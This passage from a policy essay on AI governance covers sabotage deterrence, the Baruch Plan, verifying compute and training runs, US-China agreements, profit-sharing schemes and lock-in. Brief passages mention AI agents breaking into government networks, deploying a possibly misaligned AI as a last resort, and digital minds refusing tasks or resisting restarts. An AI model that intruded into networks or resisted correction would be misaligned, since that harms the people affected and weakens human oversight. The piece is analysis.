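*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what it would take for a threat of sabotage to work. States would have to announce clear red lines that others can monitor, and be able and willing to enforce them. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. Few governments or companies would deliberately aim for that middle level. Governments might also develop methods of sabotage too slowly, or have to use them repeatedly. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian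 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

AI could also make covert sabotage impossible by improving the targeted projects' defences. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that the threat would then rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM is therefore most plausible early on, while progress depends on huge training runs that are easy to see and disrupt. GovAI wants governments to clarify beforehand how deterrence would apply during an intelligence explosion, so that nobody escalates by surprise. A company can't make such threats itself, so it would depend on its home government to deter an attack and to avoid provoking one.

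### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for offering to give up a technological monopoly dates from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and tell the authority how to make them.

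Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. The Soviet government refused to give up its veto. It expected America's friends to dominate the new authority and saw foreign inspectors as a threat to its security and independence.

The American timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets wanted the United States to disarm first, before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first, and neither could guarantee what it would do later. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland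 abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, and the United States tested two of its own in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations. A holder could still avoid one of the plan's weaknesses by dividing an agreement into small steps, each requiring both sides to give something up.

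AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the analogy. Uranium plants are large and hard to move, while a thief can copy model weights onto a few drives. AI could help design better AI, so a lead in it might grow in a way that the American lead in bombs did not. If AI made research ten times faster, a four-year monopoly would allow as much research as 40 years at the old pace. The US government also controlled its bombs, whereas private companies own most advanced AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of people. Because they have customers, these companies would resist handing AI to an international authority far more than anyone resisted handing over the bomb.

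### What inspectors could verify

Chips are the best place to start, because the most advanced ones come from very few factories.

| Subject | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many each factory makes and who buys them | Old stocks, smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Data centres | The location and size of large sites, from satellite images and electricity use | Many small sites, or chips inside an ordinary factory |
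| Training | Whether a declared training run matches its records | A run on undeclared chips |
| Use of finished models | How much computing power a site uses | Whether the AI is serving customers or doing research |
| Ideas and weights | Very little | A better algorithm, or a copy that someone kept |

To check a training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save regular snapshots of the model and send them a hash of each one. They would later pick stretches of the run at random, repeat the calculations on trusted computers and see whether they got almost the same snapshots. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of exposing at least one. Passing this check would be strong evidence that the developer had reported the run accurately, but it wouldn't rule out other, undeclared runs.

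Inspectors have missed undeclared work before. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but did not detect a large secret weapons programme, which became known only after the Gulf War.

A limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for past language models, a developer needs only an eighth as much after two years. The states in an agreement would have to keep lowering the limit, and would have to lower it more often if research sped up.

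Karnofsky suggested building chips that let other parties monitor how heavily someone uses them, or even shut them down. States could then give one another access, much as members of the Open Skies treaty let one another fly over their territory to observe military forces. But a hacker might be able to shut down the chips too, and an attacker could use a list of every data centre to choose targets. Inspectors could reduce the danger by installing devices that report only whether a site is within its limit. Both sides would have to trust those devices, so their engineers should design and test them together.

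### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He added that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, and that he thought it was "probably many years behind" in that effort.

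Export controls can lengthen a lead, giving the leader more time for safety work. But they also reduce what the rival would lose by attacking. In the earlier example, trade worth 10 was just enough to make waiting the rival's better choice, and a ban would remove that trade. The rival may also see controls as preparation for domination. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus in China that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If that happens, foreign inspectors will lose an easy way to count China's chips.

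Chip export controls may still be worth keeping despite these drawbacks, because unrestricted sales could shorten the lead to almost nothing. A government could also use the controls to bargain, offering more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that house them. If the controls keep tightening and the rival's best models don't fall further behind, the government is provoking its rival for little benefit.

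### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, pointed out that the two countries had held no official talks on AI for more than two years. Xiao wanted practical cooperation alongside competition.

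The written commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. The two match closely on substance but differ on the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's list still calls it AI.

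| Subject | What both governments put in writing | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round by November | Bessent: the two sides would share testing methods |
| Incidents | Set up a communication channel | Bessent: the channel would give direct alerts of serious incidents |
| Military AI | Nothing specific to AI | Bessent: people must be involved in military decisions |
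| Limits on development | Nothing | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |

Bessent described the plans for testing methods and alerts before the November meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries would conclude as soon as possible.

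Neither government has publicly defined an "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, the channel could prevent a disaster. If the OpenAI agents that got into American government websites had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack. A quick explanation would help, but the American government might not know about the break-in if the company had failed to notice it.

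The claim about military AI is harder to assess. On television the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A single drone strike would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), the account by China's state news agency, quotes Xi on human control of AI in general but doesn't mention a military agreement. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported agreement on guardrails without describing them.

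American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A week after the Washington summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

None of this would do much to reassure a government that feared domination, because no one has agreed to stop anything or allow inspections. The dialogue could still prepare for a stronger agreement. Some prominent Chinese experts also worry about catastrophic risks from AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the researcher Yi Zeng as saying that there is no practical way yet to keep superintelligence from posing a catastrophic risk. MIRI campaigns for international limits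 on AI, so it has a reason to highlight such statements, and experts don't make Chinese policy. A useful next step would be a joint exercise in which each side reports an invented incident and times the other's reply.

### Suppressing dangerous projects as a last resort

If talks fail and someone is about to deploy a system that could cause a global catastrophe, Karnofsky would want governments to consider cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. A careful developer could urge governments to act and supply them with surveillance tools or other technology. Karnofsky also allowed that it might be right to deploy an AI with a real chance of being misaligned, if standing by would be more dangerous. He called this a last resort, because any developer is likely to be biased towards thinking that deploying first would make the world safer.

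That bias is also the main argument against attacking a rival's project. A holder can describe any competitor as reckless, and secret evidence would make the accusation hard to test. Asking governments for help can also backfire if they respond by rushing to deploy their own systems. International law allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which China and the United States can each veto.

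A strike might also achieve little. Bombs would destroy chips but not the knowledge of how to train a model. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme.

Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre has a 20% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, which is an average of 200 million deaths. To save as many lives as it takes on average, the strike would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 200 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 2.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks the state's AI project has a 50% chance of killing everyone could find the strike easy to justify, but someone who puts the chance at 1% could not justify it even if it were certain to end the danger. The people who order a strike would probably have very little evidence for choosing between such estimates.

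Before considering force, a government should show its evidence to states that don't benefit from its lead, offer the other project its safety methods and try to cut off that project's supply of chips. A company should never attempt a strike or a cyberattack itself, because it has no authority to start what might become a war. Its role should end once it has given the evidence to governments.

### States with no frontier AI

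Most countries can't build or sabotage the leading AI systems, but would suffer from an accident or a war between the countries that can. The United States and China are competing for their support. Asia Times reported that in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Free models are useful, but they don't give a country any say over what the most advanced laboratories do.

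A few of these countries have leverage. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines, and countries with cheap electricity can host data centres. A host could demand inspections or a key in return, though the data centre might become a target for sabotage. Countries without such assets could bargain as a group or supply inspectors whom both sides trust more than they trust each other.

States asked to forgo advanced AI should insist that inspection rights and warnings of dangerous incidents take effect on the day they sign. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows why they should be careful about the terms. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and many of the other states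 complain that they gave up the option of acquiring their own for a promise they can't enforce.

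## Share the gains

A government or company that promises to share the gains from AI should say exactly what it will share. It could give people income, ownership, access to the AI, or the discoveries the AI makes, and none of these guarantees the others. In the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology but never specified how much, so nobody could prove that they had shared too little.

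Suppose a company's AI designs a better tuberculosis vaccine, and the company pays every Kenyan $50 a year out of its profits. Kenyans can't buy the vaccine with that money if the company sells it only in richer countries. If the company gives Kenya the formula instead, Kenya still needs a factory and the money to run it. Access to the AI would let Kenyan scientists study problems that the company ignores, but the company could raise the price or end their access. Shares in the company would entitle Kenyans to part of its profits, but it may pay no dividends for years if it reinvests everything.

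Income is the easiest of these to take away. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the payment depended on the annual budget. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. Alaskans can vote against the politicians responsible, but Kenyans who relied on an American company's payments would have no such vote and no property for a court to protect. Shares would give them property, and voting shares would also give them some control.

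### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at GovAI when it was part of Oxford University, was the first detailed proposal for sharing AI profits. Under it, AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The paper used 1% of world output as a rough threshold for a windfall and found no company in history that had earned so much in a year.

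Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The table applies it to a company with profits equal to 2% of world output. The last column assumes world output of $120 trillion, roughly its present level.

| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Rate | Amount owed, as a share of world output | Amount owed in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
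| First 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Next 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% | $10.8 billion |
| Next 1% | 20% | 0.2% | $240 billion |
| Total: 2% | | 0.209% | $250.8 billion |

The company would owe about 10% of its $2.4 trillion profit. That would provide about $31 a year for each person in the world, or about $358 for each of the poorest 700 million. The 20% rate continues until profits reach 10% of world output, and profits above that are charged at 50%.

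The clause is cheap for a company that signs early. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. It would owe about $488 billion a year, but using a 10% discount rate, they put the expected cost in 2019 at only about $650 million, because the payments were unlikely and decades away. The low expected cost makes it easier for directors, who have a legal duty to the company, to approve the contract. Approval would be much harder at a company that already has the capability. If that company had an even chance of owing the same sum every year, starting in three years, the expected cost would be about $2 trillion at the same discount rate.

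No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause, although OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report. OpenAI's cap on its first investors' returns had a similar purpose, but the company removed it in 2025.

A company that did sign might try to move its profits to a subsidiary. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by making the contract cover the whole corporate group. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help much either, because the sale price would count as profit. A company could more easily avoid paying by spending the money. If it put all its revenue into new chips, it would report little profit and owe nothing, even if investors valued it at trillions of dollars. The payments could depend on market value instead, but then a company might owe money in a year when it made a loss. A company this rich might also become too powerful for a court to make it pay.

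### Other ways to share

A government that runs its own AI may have no profits to donate, so it would need a different formula, such as donating a fixed share of its computing power. The table compares the clause with the main alternatives.

| Method | Who pays | Who receives | When payment starts | How the holder could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Owners of companies that sign | Potentially anyone in the world | When profits pass 0.1% of world output | Refuse to sign, or keep reported profits low |
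| Taxes | Companies and investors | Whomever the legislature chooses, usually its own citizens | Soon after the law takes effect | Move profits abroad or lobby for exemptions |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers or company owners, depending on how the fund gets its shares | Citizens, through payments or public services | When the investments produce cash | Pay no dividends, or challenge the law |
| Direct share grants | Existing owners, whose stakes shrink | Named individuals | At once as wealth, later as cash | Move the valuable business to another company |
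| Foundation ownership | Other owners, who hold less of the company | Whomever the foundation chooses | When the foundation approves grants | Fill the foundation's board with friends who give little away |
| Guaranteed computing power | The owner of the chips | Chosen people, universities or governments | When the owner sets the chips aside | Offer an outdated model or a long queue |

A government can escape its own tax or fund more easily than a company can, because it can repeal the law. Recipients are safer if they own the shares directly, or if another country holds some of the chips.

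Elected governments can spend tax money on whatever voters want, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall than their clause. But the clause needs only a company's consent and can easily send money across borders. Rich countries also raise about half their revenue from personal incomes and payrolls, and if AI replaced many workers, this revenue would fall just as more people needed help. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund, and a four-day week* (2026) describes OpenAI's answer to this problem. In June Amodei suggested funding long-term income support through taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

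### Public stakes in AI companies

Sanders's bill would give the American public half of every company with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue. Each company would have to issue new shares to a public fund, so one with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint company directors. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders.

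The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders estimated that this would initially provide about $1,000 a person, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Paying 340 million Americans that much would cost $340 billion a year, so the fund would need to be worth $6.8 trillion and the companies $13.6 trillion. That total is conceivable because the bill also covers companies that make AI chips or run data centres.

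Finding the cash would be harder, because the fund couldn't sell its shares and would have to rely on dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, and large technology companies typically pay out less than 1% of their value a year. Early payments could therefore be far below $1,000 unless the fund used its votes to demand bigger dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest.

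The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. If it did pass, companies or their shareholders might argue that it was unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) points out.

President Trump has discussed smaller, voluntary stakes. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government and American households would receive the returns. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the company had discussed a 5% stake. OpenAI had itself called for a public wealth fund in April; Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists its other proposals. But *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism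 existed, and the White House had published no details by July.

A small stake in a huge company is worth a lot in total but not much per person. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. That is a one-time gain of about $176 for each American.

eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes another idea: putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for American children. A later government would find it harder to take back shares that people own individually. But poor people may have to sell early. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few people ended up owning the most valuable companies. Barring sales for several years would reduce this danger, but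 it would also keep the money from people who need it now.

Public ownership also gives a government a reason to go easy on the companies it should restrain. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. If every voter received $1,000 a year from AI companies, a politician who wanted to halt a dangerous training run would have to justify a smaller payment. Norway avoids a similar conflict by investing its oil fund entirely abroad. An American fund could gradually exchange its AI shares for a worldwide portfolio, but Sanders's bill rules this out so that the government keeps its shareholder votes.

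### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the largest existing experiment in charitable ownership of an AI company. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). On paper this made it the richest charity in the United States. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, or 0.025% of what it held.

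The foundation received its stake only in October 2025, so it is harsh to judge it by the first year's figure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. If it gave away 5% a year, the rate American law requires of most private grant-making foundations, it would need more than $8 billion. It might have to sell shares to raise that money, which would weaken its position as an owner.

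The public has little say over how fast the foundation gives or to whom. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, reports that two state attorneys general obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI. It says the most important one requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That duty protects people from a reckless product launch but doesn't entitle anyone to a grant. State officials could require a minimum yearly payout and reserve part of it for people outside the United States.

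### Computing power as a benefit

In 2024 Altman suggested that people might one day receive a share of computing power instead of a basic income. They could use it, sell it or donate it to research. This would give them both access to the AI and an asset that might gain value as AI improved.

If a company with a million advanced chips divided 10% of them equally among everyone in the world, each person would get only about six minutes on one chip per year. The same 100,000 chips could do much more if 100 countries each received 1,000 for their universities and health ministries. So far, companies have offered far less. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offered researchers up to $1 million in credits for its AI, but only for work on policy ideas like those in the paper.

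A guarantee should specify which model people can use as well as how many chips they get. Cotra proposes that companies sell the models they use internally. The holder should similarly commit to giving recipients each new model within days of using it internally, unless safety testing shows that wider access would be dangerous. Chips in the recipients' own territory would be harder for the holder to take back, but recipients would still need its permission to run its latest model. If the public has to wait longer for each new model than for the last, the guarantee is losing its value.

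### Medicines and other discoveries

Many countries can use the same formula without using it up, so harmless discoveries should be the easiest gains to share. Yet people in poorer countries have often waited years for medicines that already existed.

In 1996 doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of drugs that turned a fatal infection into a manageable one. The drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year. It could do this because India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves. Even so, by the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the 6 million people in low- and middle-income countries who urgently needed treatment were receiving it. Many places also lacked clinics and money.

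Patents are one cause of such delays. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to sell an invention, usually for 20 years, in exchange for publishing how it works. Legislators could shorten that term if research sped up, since 20 years could then bring as much progress as two centuries did at the old pace. But American and British courts have ruled that only a person can be an inventor. A company whose AI invented a drug without enough human help might get no patent and instead keep its manufacturing method secret, with no legal time limit.

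Open publication works well for mathematics and software, but making a vaccine also takes equipment and practical skill. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its patents on COVID-19 vaccines during the pandemic. It didn't teach other manufacturers how to make its vaccine, and in early 2022 the South African company Afrigen was still producing its own version only in laboratory quantities.

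The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation, negotiates licences that let other companies make patented drugs for poorer countries. The HIV drug dolutegravir entered the pool in 2014, less than a year after American regulators approved it. By 2018 manufacturers were selling a drug combination containing it for about $75 per patient per year. But the patent owner decides which countries a licence covers, and often leaves out those with a growing middle class.

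An advance purchase is a promise to buy a medicine before it is ready, which encourages companies to develop drugs for people who can't pay much. But the buyers also need a guaranteed place in the queue for supplies. COVAX, an international scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022. Rich countries had ordered first, and India restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier. A year after Britain began vaccinating people, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

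A government or company with this AI could license each new medicine to manufacturers on several continents before testing ends, and pay engineers to teach them how to make it. It should also publish how much later each medicine reaches poor countries than rich ones. Governments can override patents when a company refuses to license them, but they can also ban exports, so foreign buyers shouldn't rely on a single country's factories.

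### People whose work trained the AI

Sanders's bill calls AI a public resource because companies trained it on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats profit-sharing as a way to acknowledge the human work behind AI, but does not settle how to pay people as a trained model keeps producing value.

Lawsuits compensate only some of these people. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. Music companies have since sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026). A person who spent years answering strangers' questions on a public forum has no comparable case and will probably get nothing.

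Nobody can say how much of a model's ability came from one song or one forum post, so this argument supports a broad payment better than individual royalties. The argument also supports paying people in other countries, because their writing trained the same models. The bill says the wealth "must benefit humanity" but limits the payments to people in the United States.

### Displaced workers

People who lose their jobs to AI need more money than everyone else, and sooner. The Windfall Clause could pay them too late, because workers can lose their jobs long before any company earns 1% of world output. A universal dividend pays them too little. If the government split $340 billion among 10 million displaced workers rather than the whole population, each worker would get $34,000 instead of $1,000.

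If aid goes only to people who lost a job because of AI, someone has to decide who they are. An American programme for workers hurt by foreign trade made them show that trade was the cause. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it has accepted no new groups of workers since. OpenAI has proposed safety nets that start automatically. Unemployment in an industry or region could trigger them, so workers wouldn't have to prove why they lost their jobs.

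The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread job disruption from AI as of July 2026, so governments may still have time to build such a system. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter May 2026* (2026) reports that California's governor has ordered a study of ways to support displaced workers.

### Foreigners

Many countries escaped poverty by using cheap labour to make goods for export. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could close off this route. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to an American company's machines would get nothing from an American tax or wealth fund, but would still share any danger the AI creates.

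Money also does more good in poor countries. Average monthly income per person is €290 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with €4,590 in North America and Oceania, according to the Global Justice Project's *The Global Justice Report*. A €29 payment is a tenth of a month's income in the first region and less than a hundredth in the second. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* proposes a trust that would hold assets for all of humanity and pay the poorest people first.

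American politicians have little reason to support this, since foreigners can't vote for them. Görgen points out that most of the world was absent when American companies and officials settled who would oversee AI. Foreigners therefore need rights that don't depend on next year's American budget, such as shares held by an international fund. Such rights would also give a rival state something to lose, which makes it less likely to attack.

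### Whether growth would be enough

One argument against all these schemes is that growth will make everyone richer without them. Cheaper medicine, energy and software would help people who own no shares. Technology has greatly improved most people's lives over the long run, including those of people who never invested in a railway or a factory.

But the gains from new technology can take longer than a working life to reach workers. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages later grew faster, but factories still needed workers then. If AI could do nearly all the work, wages might not recover in the same way.

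Suppose an economy's total income is 100 and workers earn 60 of it. If AI doubles total income to 200 but cuts workers' share to 20%, they earn 40, a third less than before. If total income grows tenfold and their share falls to 10%, they earn 100, two-thirds more than before. Fast enough growth could therefore leave workers better off as a group even if their share fell, though some would still lose everything. It would do less for a country whose exports nobody wanted any more. The holder should watch typical incomes in each country, because world output could soar while many people became poorer.

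### The effect on investment

Redistribution can also shrink the gains by discouraging people from producing them. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion, but otherwise earns nothing. It returns $20 billion on average, so it is worth trying. If the government takes half the earnings, the average return falls to $10 billion and investors have no reason to take the risk. If the government takes a tenth, the average return is still $18 billion.

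Sanders's bill is especially vulnerable to this objection. Whenever a company sold new shares to raise money, or gave them to its employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* adds that government directors would create perverse incentives and harm competition. Investors might also fear that a government that had taken half of their company would take more later.

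Economists have a more general version of the objection. In the 1980s Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd each argued that governments should eventually stop taxing capital, because the tax reduces investment, which lowers wages. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that this conclusion often fails even in the original models. The case against taxing capital is weaker still if the new capital is AI that replaces workers, since more investment might then reduce wages.

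The Windfall Clause should discourage investment less, because it takes little until profits are enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues still worry that investors would prefer companies that hadn't signed. A law covering every competitor would solve that problem within a country, but not between countries. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that somewhat weaker incentives may be acceptable when the public bears many of the risks, and people who want AI to develop more slowly might even welcome them.

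Legislators can limit the damage by setting the rate before investors commit their money and not changing it afterwards. If AI companies still raise money easily and keep building data centres, the rate is probably not too high.

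## Keep irreversible decisions open

A government or company whose research had sped up tenfold could face many irreversible choices within a few years. For example, nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied its weights, or bring back a spacecraft that has left the solar system at nearly the speed of light. By contrast, a legislature that sets the wrong tax on AI profits can change it the next year.

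### What lock-in means

Lock-in happens when a state of affairs becomes very hard for later people to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain moment if it could have turned out in many ways before then, but only a few of those remain likely afterwards.

The philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. This definition may not cover an immortal dictator who could give up power but never will, because the dictator is able to change things. The predictive definition does cover the dictator, but it also covers a society that remains open to argument and has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

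### How fast research could cause it

Regimes have usually ended through invasion, rebellion, new technology or the death of their leaders. AI could weaken each of these causes. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, so a ruler who never aged might prevent such change. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that if dictators did not age, they would stay in power only four years longer on average. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would probably help a dictator more than a longer life would.

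A regime could become permanent even if it was insecure at first. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each period in power to make the next one safer. For example, a regime might have a 20% chance of falling in its first decade. If the risk stays at 20% every decade, the regime has about an 11% chance of lasting a century. If it halves the risk each decade, it has about a 65% chance of lasting a century, and nearly the same chance of lasting indefinitely.

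Values could also become fixed in AI systems. A government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, store copies in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep them identical. If later versions disagreed about what the constitution meant, the government could restart an original copy and ask it. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

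An AI that keeps learning might drift from its original values, and Finnveden and colleagues say they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a regime willing to give up technological progress and economic growth could last millions of years on Earth. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, counted lock-in among the weakest points of his argument. Permanent lock-in is therefore a serious possibility but not established, and even a regime that lasted 200 years would be bad enough to be worth preventing.

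The third route is through space. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so whoever first built industry elsewhere in the solar system could far outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from that land.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, for instance because a cloud of dust would destroy a ship approaching at nearly the speed of light. This claim is speculative, and they know of no standard analysis of it. If it is true, the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when the first ships left, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

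Finally, early rules might lock in how people treat digital minds, meaning AI systems whose own welfare might matter morally. Nobody knows what would make an AI conscious. Companies selling AI companions have a reason to make them seem to have feelings, while companies selling AI labour have a reason to train it to deny having any. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory farming, which kills more than 70 billion chickens a year. Once an economy depended on unpaid digital workers, their owners would fight any law protecting the workers. Later investigators would also have poor evidence, because a model trained to deny having feelings would do so whether or not it had any.

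### What can wait for better advice

A holder might hope to leave all these questions to a wiser AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a problem can probably wait if it won't arrive before AI can help solve it, and if the opportunity to deal with it won't close before then. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, may achieve little if AI will soon do it much faster.

Opportunities can close early because the first rules set precedents, institutions take years to build, and some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, because 20% would meet most of their needs. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to agree to share.

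Legislators need to decide who should command an automated army before they automate it. AI could help someone seize power before it is good enough to advise a country on how to prevent this, and any better AI that came later might belong to whoever had seized power.

Dividing up other star systems can wait, but only if nobody claims them first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or other bodies as territory, but it doesn't clearly settle who owns what a company mines there. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to reach major new agreements on space by about 2027, which could set precedents for much larger claims. They suggest requiring broad international consent for any mission beyond the solar system. Limits on mining could be temporary, or could start only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries and companies would give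 up little by accepting such limits today, when no one is ready to settle another star.

A full list of rights for digital minds can wait, because later research may show which systems can suffer. Some protections are urgent, though, because the systems that need them may already be in use. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that any sentient AI should be able to express its interests accurately and refuse a task for good reasons. They also consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would stop an owner from restarting an earlier copy of a mind that had objected.

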